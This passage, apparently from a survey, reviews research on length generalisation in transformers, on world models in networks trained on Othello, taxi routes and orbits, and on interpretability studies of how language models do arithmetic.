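In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, this learner considers the transformers that match the rule on every input up to length n/2 and picks one with nearly the lowest complexity penalty. If the rule belongs to a certain class, the chosen transformer is also right on every input up to length n once n is large enough. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes this as convergence to one underlying algorithm. Ordinary training neither covers every short input nor minimises this penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success in practice.

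The class includes every rule that a program can express in C-RASP, a language whose main operation is counting how many symbols so far meet some condition. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found a procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express any given language that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, C-RASP can express the set of strings made from the blocks ab and bbaa, but not the similar-looking set made from ab and aabb. Transformers handle greater lengths in the first set but fail to in the second.

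A hand calculation shows the difference. If a is a step up and b is a step down, then with the blocks ab and aabb, the unfinished strings aabba and abaab both have three steps up and two down, and their visit counts match at every height. But another a can follow only the first string, so these counts don't determine what can come next. With the blocks ab and bbaa, the height alone determines what can come next, except at height −1, one step below the start. There, the counts settle it, because the number of visits to −1 is exactly twice the number of visits to −2 if the next symbol must be a, and one more than twice if it must be b.

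Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages in C-RASP and fell rapidly for the others. For each language they chose the settings that did best on the longest strings, and their main results show the best run after up to 1,000 random starts. The results are therefore good evidence of what transformers can learn, but weaker evidence of what a typical run learns. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) connects the same theory to a known weakness of transformers. They make persistent occasional errors on the "flip-flop" task, where a network must recall the last bit it was told to store.

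Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found less clear-cut results in a broader comparison, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256, with five random seeds for each combination of three network sizes and nine ways of encoding position. A task passed if at least one network stayed above 90% at every size, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Six of the 16 tasks passed, including majority votes, and ten failed, including addition and parity. C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes correctly, more than any of the six rival theories. Two of its three errors were predicting that bracket languages with limited nesting would pass.

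The best position code depended on the task. Transformers could look up a symbol by its position within a limited range with codes built from sine waves. They could find what followed an earlier copy of the current symbol with codes for relative distance, but in only 5 of the 27 combinations. They could match one kind of bracket to any depth only without position codes, in one combination and with one of the five seeds. Someone who had tried a single standard design could easily have concluded that transformers can't learn these rules.

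Networks failed much earlier on parity. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, yet networks trained on 65,536 examples of that length got just 50–59% of their training examples right. They hadn't learned a shortcut or even memorised the answers. Liu and colleagues had given their transformers the correct state after every symbol, which probably made the task much easier. Altabaa and colleagues similarly found that a graph task became learnable when they supplied more labels for each example. Writing out steps also helped pretrained models. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, the largest tested.

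### The argument for exact learning

György and colleagues attribute such failures to the training objective. Training lowers the average error on one distribution, whereas exact learning requires doing well on every possible distribution, including one made up entirely of ties or of strings like "25.net". They conclude that researchers who want reliable reasoning should make exact correctness the goal and design training methods for it.

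Their example of comparing two binary numbers can be strengthened to apply to a single rule and an ordinary learner. Suppose the rule is "is the left number larger or equal?" and every 0 and 1 in the inputs is exchanged. This reverses the order of any two different numbers. For example, 5 and 3, written 101 and 011, become 010 and 100, which are 2 and 4. Exchanging the labels yes and no as well gives the rule "is the left number larger?". A training procedure that treats both digits alike and both labels alike therefore cannot favor either rule until the data include a pair of equal numbers, the only case where the rules differ. Their lower bound on the number of random examples thus holds for such a learner even on this one rule.

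The difficulty comes from the random examples as much as from the learner. György and colleagues also prove that, for any linear rule of this kind on d binary digits, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which a maximum-margin classifier, which puts its boundary as far as possible from the examples, learns the exact rule. For two 20-digit binary numbers, that is at most 82 examples. But finding such a set requires knowing the rule, and a more flexible learner would need a larger set.

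Changing the task can also help. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on small logic puzzles from one generator did badly on puzzles from another. One such puzzle asks whether someone is grumpy, given that the person is frail and that frail people are grumpy. When a transformer's training data included each deduction in writing, its accuracy was 100% on puzzles from the same generator and 99.9% on puzzles from the other. György and colleagues still count this as a failure, because exact learning allows no errors.

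### Limits of the architecture and ambiguous data

A network that fails on longer inputs may still have learned a rule. Its architecture may be unable to carry out the rule at that length, or it may have learned a different rule from the one being tested, one that fits the training data equally well.

*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) calculates the share of all weight settings, within fixed limits, that solve a task exactly at length n. For parity in a one-layer transformer, this share drops to zero. Each neuron can add only one bend to the output as the count of 1s rises, so a network with eight neurons can change its answer at most nine times. Parity on ten bits requires ten changes, so no amount of training data would make this network exact.

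The most useful case is a lookup task, in which the network must return the bit at a given position k. Exact solutions exist at every length n, but their share shrinks as 1/n³. To find position k, the network must give it the highest attention score. One kind of error in the weights shifts the scores of neighbouring positions in proportion to k², so a shift of 0.5 at position 50 becomes 50 at position 500. Networks trained on up to 51 bits learned the task at those lengths, but averaged only 60% accuracy at ten times the length, where guessing gives 50%.

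Zhu and Chiang then changed the architecture so that this error no longer grew with length. The share of exact solutions now shrank only as 1/n, and accuracy at ten times the training length rose to 85%. The training procedure was the same, so much of the original failure came from the architecture. The first networks probably had roughly the right method but imprecise constants, like the ten-weight network that compared two numbers with slightly unequal weights. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems, also improved results on copying, parity and addition.

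Other failures occur because the training data fit more than one rule. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, networks trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all, presumably because some simpler program fitted those sequences. Networks that wrote sums in the usual order failed on long carries until the training data included enough of them.

Even complete data up to some length may not be enough to determine the rule. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, consider a learner that sees every string up to length N and knows that the true rule has a C-RASP program of at most a given size. They prove that no algorithm can calculate, from that size, an N that is always sufficient, even for programs that correspond to two layers. For any equation in whole numbers, there is a program that accepts a string only if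 its letter counts solve the equation. This program and one that rejects everything agree on all strings too short to hold a solution, and no algorithm can tell for every equation whether a solution exists. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient N exists, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program. These are worst cases, and simple rules such as majority need only short strings.

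György and colleagues could accept most of this, since their own example with ties is a case of ambiguous data. But the point still weakens the inference from a wrong answer on a long input to the claim that the network only ever had a statistical approximation. A wrong answer could come from a table of counts, a patchwork of heuristics or the right method with imprecise weights. One way to find out which is to repair the architecture while keeping the data fixed, as Zhu and Chiang did.

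The email network's error is harder to attribute to limited capacity or long inputs. An LSTM can easily represent an automaton with a dozen states, and "25.net" is shorter than the addresses in the training data. The 40,000 training strings were consistent with other rules too, but a learning method strongly biased toward small automata would have been unlikely to produce a rule too complicated for a 134-state automaton to describe.

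## Networks trained on data from road maps, board games and planetary orbits

The email network learned from whole, labeled strings. In other studies, the training data contain only a system's output, and the network has to infer the state that produced it. A record of an Othello game lists the moves but not the board, and a list of a taxi's turns doesn't include its position.

Researchers call a network's internal version of such a system a *world model*. They disagree about which networks have one, partly because it is easy to confuse three claims:

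1. A researcher can decode the system's current state from the network's internal activity.
2. The network uses that state to choose its output.
3. The network updates the state by the system's true rule.

*MetaOthello* (2026) makes a similar separation by defining a game as a starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the board after a move. A network could represent the board correctly and use it to choose legal moves, yet compute that board by a method other than the update rule.

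### The board inside an Othello network

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to continue Othello games from lists of moves alone. Most later studies use an eight-layer version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move it ranks highest is illegal about 0.01% of the time.

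The researchers looked for the board by training *probes*, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. Non-linear probes recovered the board better than linear ones. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained the difference by showing that the network represents a disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so no single direction in the network's activity stands for black. A linear probe trained to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" could recover the board.

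Both studies also edited the network's internal representation of the board, and the network's moves changed to match the edit. Unlike probing alone, this provides evidence that the network uses the representation.

Neither result shows how the network computes the board position. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe recovered the board even from a network with one layer, which is too few to apply dozens of moves in sequence. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. This is evidence that the board can be decoded from more networks, but it doesn't show that any of them applies the true update rule.

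### Many local rules

Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't update the board move by move through a game of up to 60 moves. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and three colleagues reported in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network seems instead to add up the results of many rules about small parts of the board.

One of these rules applies when a player has placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is wrong if B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. Lin and colleagues often saw the network's estimate of a square swing back and forth from layer to layer, as one would expect if the network combined many unreliable rules.

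They also studied how the network gets from the board to a legal move. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, and found 610 neurons that each detect a group of patterns for one particular move almost perfectly. Neurons in three of the layers covered 75% of the patterns this accurately. Disabling one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, so the network doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

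A reader objected that many local checks can still amount to an algorithm, since an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of them. The reader argued that if a short description generates all the checks, then running them in parallel is just another way to carry out the algorithm.

The 1,036 patterns can be described briefly. They are all the possible lines of one or more opposing discs that run from any square, in any direction, to a disc of the player's own colour. There are 336 in rows, 336 in columns and 364 on diagonals. A network that checked all of them correctly would apply the validation rule exactly. The objection is weaker for the rule about A4, because that rule isn't part of the true update rule and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but their best guess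 was a collection of independent heuristics.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) likewise describes a two-step procedure of updating the board and then finding the legal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, argue that decoding the board is not enough to show that a network has learned how the board changes. They divide illegal moves into those on occupied squares, those that trap no discs, and those that would be legal only for the opponent. The total probability that Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

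That figure is compatible with an error rate of 0.01%, because the network's most probable move can be legal even when the network assigns some probability to illegal ones. But sampling moves from those probabilities would produce far more illegal moves than always choosing the most probable one.

Cao and colleagues could also tell legal moves from illegal ones with linear probes. They tested a cruder detector that needed no labelled examples and measured how far the network's activity shifts from one move to the next. It ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They leave open whether the network itself uses any of these signals.

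### A street map with impossible streets

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a network has learned how a game works. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the grid is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

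They treated the system as a finite automaton and proposed two tests that use continuations several moves long. In both tests, a network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state, such as two routes to the same corner with the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network distinguishes them. Suppose a taxi can go east from either of two corners, but can then turn north only if it started from the first. The sequence "east, north" distinguishes the corners, though "east" alone does not.

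Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as N or SW. One network learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, and another from random walks. (A third, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, did about as well as the first.)

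| | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression | 10% | 50% |
| Distinction (share of true differences found) | 20% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced at random | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% replaced | 8% | 100% |
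| Valid routes, 75% replaced | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route network found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but a few detours made it fail. Its low distinction score is partly a result of its training. A network that predicted shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would reject many continuations that the map allows. The failures after detours are stronger evidence that the network had not learned the map, because after a detour it only had to reach the destination by legal turns.

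The random-walk network handled detours much better, but the study's best-known result concerns flaws in the map implied by its routes. Vafa and colleagues had the network generate 6,400 routes and reconstructed a map from them, adding a street only when a route could not fit the real ones. This map had streets that pass over others and streets whose labels contradict their direction, such as one labelled northwest that runs east. They also reconstructed a map from correct routes with turns changed at random, at the same error rate, and it was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network had an incoherent map and wasn't just making occasional mistakes.

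The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two kinds of error affect the route differently. A random change to one turn leaves the rest of the route correct, and one short extra street can repair it. If a network loses track of its position, its later turns may all fit the wrong part of the city, and repairing the route may take much stranger streets. A network that has learned the correct map but loses track of its position could therefore also produce a map full of impossible streets.

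The compression score of 50% is also less damning than it sounds, because the researchers tried 30 continuations for each pair of routes and scored the pair zero if even one failed. If failures were independent and equally common for all pairs, a failure rate of 2.3% per continuation would reduce the score to 50%.

The same tests gave different results for two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 98% for compression and at least 99% for distinction. The one trained on tournament games scored 0% for compression, although the moves it rated most likely were almost always legal. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, 97% of the first network's games stayed legal, compared with 5% of the second's. Tournament players avoid bad moves, so the second network's training data rarely included the positions that follow them.

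### A faithful map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the network's activity at least 90% of the time.

To test whether the network uses this position, they chose pairs of intersections that are both one turn away from a destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's activity pattern and added the other's. The network switched to the turn that would be right from the other intersection in 93% of 200 such cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when they used the patterns of random intersections.

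The researchers also tested how the network updates its position. They inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a turn to make and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. This is more direct evidence about updating than the Othello probes provide, but it also shows that the update isn't perfectly reliable.

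Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to interference. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their patterns overlap. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long route that is still far from its destination, and a wrong intersection can then become the most active. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

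Their results also suggest that the compression test mostly measured how hard it is to keep track of a long route. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the network had correctly represented the shared intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination further away, which made the continuations longer, the score fell from 98% to 17%.

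If losing position causes the failures, strengthening the signal for the correct position should prevent them. Beckmann and colleagues did this after every turn:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routes with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour test passed | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 52.4% | 69.1% |

The correction removed about two thirds of the routes with illegal turns, but only a quarter of the failures on detours and a third of the compression failures. So interference is a well-supported cause of these errors, but either the correction was incomplete or something else also contributes.

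The criticism of the shortest-route network still holds. Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7% of intersections from it to the same standard, although it did represent the direction of the destination. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 91%, which is an average over positions in test routes. The training data evidently mattered more than the network's size, since a much smaller network trained on random walks also had an accurate map.

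Changing the training objective can also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and more robust handling of detours on the same benchmark with a changed objective, although predicting several turns at once slightly reduced how precisely the network distinguished states. Beckmann and colleagues trained a small network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. A probe could then recover 94.8% of the streets, up from 81.9%, but the network's compression score rose only from 52% to 56%.

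### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns the law of gravity. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

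The *inductive bias probe* tests what the network does when it has to learn something new from little data. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should extrapolate from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are the quantities that matter in Newton's theory. The researchers trained copies of the network on 100 small data sets, each with a different target calculated from those quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

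They then trained the network to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to describe the predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. The same program found the correct formula from the predictions of a simple model that received the true masses and distances.

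Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But for one of the five formulas, the search program may simply have found no clear pattern in the sample. That formula makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which is about 0.5403 for all the simulated planets because they weigh at most a thousandth of the Sun. The resulting force is practically constant, whereas the true force on a planet of given mass varies almost 20,000-fold between the smallest and largest orbital distances in the simulation.

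The same method gave poor results on Othello. The researchers assigned an arbitrary label to each board, trained networks on 100 examples and checked whether they gave the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. A transformer previously trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one with random starting weights scored 0.71, so training on the game had not made the transformer any more consistent in this new task.

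The networks tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the correct legal moves. Similarly, the taxi network had overlapping patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for distinguishing such states only when the difference affects later moves.

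These findings are compatible with the results of editing Othello-GPT's internal board, because a network can use an internal board to choose moves and still not use it when learning an unrelated task from 100 examples.

### Did the test erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the extra training destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activity. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's force estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. Retraining the whole network to predict forces gave a correlation of 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy depended on what the network had computed from the positions.

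A search for a formula to describe the probe's estimates found a 1/r² term plus a leftover term involving distance and the star's mass. This formula is closer to Newton's law, but the estimates were still off by 24.5% on average. The result suggests that the force can be decoded from the network. Internò and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the force, which would have required editing it inside the network and checking whether the predicted orbits changed.

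They blame the damage partly on narrow data, because every example used for retraining had a star of the same mass. That could explain the result for our own solar system, but not the five strange formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after training on thousands of systems whose stars had different masses.

Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. On simulated supernovae, where the original network predicted badly, a linear probe for energy had an average error of 140%, but retraining the whole network reduced this to 18%. The retrained network had learned the new task, so its lower error is little evidence of what it had learned before. A probe on an unchanged network is therefore better evidence of what the network already represents, while retraining tests whether that knowledge carries over to a new task under a particular training procedure.

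### Kepler-like and Newton-like networks

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the design choices that had kept a transformer from learning forces. The first was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the embeddings of neighbouring positions started out unrelated. Even after training, the best linear fit from the embeddings explained only 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and points on a circular orbit ended up in four blurred clusters. Internò and colleagues could read forces from activity deep in the network, which seems at odds with this result, but force was much harder to read in the early layers.

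The problem became smaller or disappeared with fewer bins or with coordinates given directly as numbers. But with plain numbers, small errors accumulated until predicted planets fell into the Sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. The numerical version then predicted better than the binned version at every amount of data they tried.

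The network still didn't represent forces accurately, and the remaining obstacle was how many past positions it could see:

| Past positions available | Fit for force | Fit for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The numbers are the share of variation that a linear probe explained. With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With two, it had to work from the planet's recent motion and the pull of the Sun:

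next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration.

For example, a planet moves in a circular orbit of radius 1 around a Sun at (0, 0), in units where the acceleration at that distance is 1 and the time step is 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), so the first two terms put it next at (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

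This makes it less surprising that force can be decoded from the network given two positions, since accurate prediction from so little information practically requires it. Liu and colleagues used probes to decode the force and the ellipse but did not edit either, so they haven't shown that either network uses the quantity decoded from it. The Kepler-like solution can be exact on this task, because each simulated planet orbits a fixed Sun, unaffected by the other planets, and so follows an exact ellipse. A network that fitted those ellipses perfectly would reproduce every orbit without computing the forces that generated it.

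A network that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions would have trouble if the planet met a second large mass, because the orbit would no longer be an ellipse. On elliptical orbits, though, the networks given longer histories of positions predicted more accurately far into the future, because noise in two positions distorts a force calculation more than noise in 100 positions distorts a fitted ellipse. Training for accurate prediction on such data therefore does not favor Newton's method.

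## Arithmetic inside large language models

The road-map and planet networks each learned from data about a single system, whereas a large language model learns from text of every kind, only some of which is arithmetic. Arithmetic is still a good way to study language models, because researchers know the rule that determines the correct answers.

A language model produces one token in each *pass* through its layers. If "158" is a single token, the model has to produce the answer to "226 − 68 =" in one pass. It can also use many passes, by writing out steps or running code, but that is a separate question.

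### Neurons that recognise patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave the models bare problems with numbers up to 300 and single-token answers. The smaller Llama got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right, while GPT-J got only 23% of additions right.

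To find the parts that matter, the researchers replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The layers of neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position, and about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for most of this computation.

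Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Another responds when the result is a multiple of 8, and a third when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues compared each neuron with a long list of such patterns. If a pattern fitted 1,000 problems, for example, they took the 1,000 problems to which the neuron responded most strongly and counted a match if at least 60% of them fitted the pattern. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

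That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because half of all problems fit the pattern "the first number is even", so a neuron with no pattern at all would score about 50% on it. Removing neurons gives better evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. In Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer from several patterns that fit the same problem brought accuracy close to zero, while removing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

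Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" whose small contributions add up, rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

### One subtraction from three partial rules

The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. Suppose three heuristics each give one vote to every answer that fits it. The first uses the range of the neuron described above, and the other two are kinds that Nikankin and colleagues looked for.

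| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 (correct) | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 188 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 157 | yes | no | no | 1 |

Each heuristic fits dozens of numbers, but only 158 fits all three. If one heuristic does not activate, the wrong answers follow a recognisable pattern. Without the range heuristic, 158 ties with 128 and 188, which are both off by 30. Without the division-by-3 heuristic, it ties with 168 and 178.

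Nikankin and colleagues' own test of errors was much cruder. They compared 50 problems that the smaller Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. They had first guessed that the model lacked heuristics for the problems it got wrong, but those problems had more matching neurons on average. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those problems. This difference fits the account, but it doesn't predict which problems the model will get wrong or what it will answer instead.

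### Fast and slow waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues found more orderly structure in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74% of held-out sums correctly. They then split each layer's scores for the possible answers into waves along the number line. A wave with period 2 favours either even or odd numbers, and one with period 10 favours every number with a particular last digit. Waves with much longer periods favour a broad region around the answer.

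The researchers filtered out the slow or the fast waves and measured the accuracy that remained:

| Removed | From attention only | From the layers of neurons only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The layers of neurons mainly determine the rough size of the answer, and attention mainly determines its last digit. The model's errors support this division. Without slow waves from the layers of neurons, the model typically got the last digit right but was off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves from attention, it was off by less than 6.

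Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on the same task from random weights. It reached only 94.4%, had no prominent fast waves and was often off by one. A smaller network, GPT-2-small, learned an approximation when trained from scratch and scored 54% on the test. With the same architecture and labelling function, it scored 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a model already trained on text.

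### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested a formula for how models represent numbers. In this formula, a number's size gives its position along a line, and its remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and 100 give its positions on four circles. Together, the line and the circles form a generalised helix. They studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

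"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on a sum with the wrong first number and inserting the internal state for the right one. Inserting the actual state raised the right answer's score by 8.3 points, and inserting a state rebuilt from the nine quantities in the helix formula raised it by 7.2. The paper proposes that the model then adds the positions on each of the helix's circles, as small transformers do in modular addition.

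For 36 + 59, the period-10 circle adds six tenths of a turn to nine tenths. That makes one and a half turns, which points to 5, the last digit of 95. If the four circles count equally, and the line is left out, the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
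| 97 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circles clearly distinguish 95 from its neighbours, which a line alone does badly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line that accounted for 99.7% of the variation in part of GPT-J's number representation, but adding numbers along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. The line is still useful because the circles can't distinguish 95 from 195, and they only weakly distinguish 95 from 85 and 105.

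GPT-J's errors match this weakness. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. Zhou and colleagues had found that wrong answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were always off by a multiple of 10, and they suspected that these models use similar waves. Such errors are only weak evidence, because someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 also answers 85. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore checked whether GPT-J's answers were 10 too small more often when the last digits added up to 10 or more. They found no significant difference, so forgotten carries are unlikely to be the main cause. They think the model goes wrong when it turns its helix for the sum into an answer.

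### Two paths through one sum

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the same sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained 30 million more readable units, called features, to stand in for the model's layers of neurons, and followed how the active features influenced one another. They checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

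One path estimates the size of 36 + 59. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". A parallel path handles the last digit, where a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to "the sum ends in 5". The only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be several units off without changing the answer, but if it were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by 10.

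Ordinary neurons need the feature for the pair 6 and 9 as an intermediate step. Suppose a neuron adds a score for the first digit to a score for the second and switches on when the total is above zero. If it switches on for 6 + 9 and for 8 + 7, the four scores sum to more than zero, so it must also switch on for 6 + 7 or for 8 + 9, neither of which ends in 5. No such neuron can therefore recognise every sum that ends in 5 directly from the two digits. It can recognise a particular pair, and a later layer can combine the pairs.

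The model also uses this feature, which belongs to a memorised table of digit pairs, in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helps the model predict the year 1995, apparently because the year before the journal's first volume ended in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

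Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found similar reuse in three Llama 3 models. They presented each calculation as a bare sum, a word problem and a line of Python, and found a set of neurons that mattered in all three. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, they copied the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activity probably contains the answer, since it comes from layers where the answer can already be decoded. The result is therefore good evidence that the three forms share a code for the answer, but weaker evidence about why the model failed.

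### One mechanism or several?

The accounts all describe a rough estimate of the result's size combined with more precise information about remainders or digits. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes to the rough estimate, while one that responds to even results serves the same function as a wave with period 2. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the waves are real but consider them only part of the mechanism.

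Researchers disagree about whether one formula generates the separate pieces. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons with waves of their four periods plus straight-line terms. When they substituted the fitted inputs, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance that those neurons provide. A common formula explains a lot of GPT-J's addition, but not all of it. The formula fitted Llama less well. Llama's neurons multiply two sums, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this lets it use other methods as well. They also could not isolate the step in which GPT-J combines the two numbers' helices into one.

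The heuristics leave the same step unexplained. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 can do so only after the network has done some of the subtraction. Both studies are compatible with regular number representations feeding into many specialised neurons, some of them irregular. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

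### Carries in longer sums

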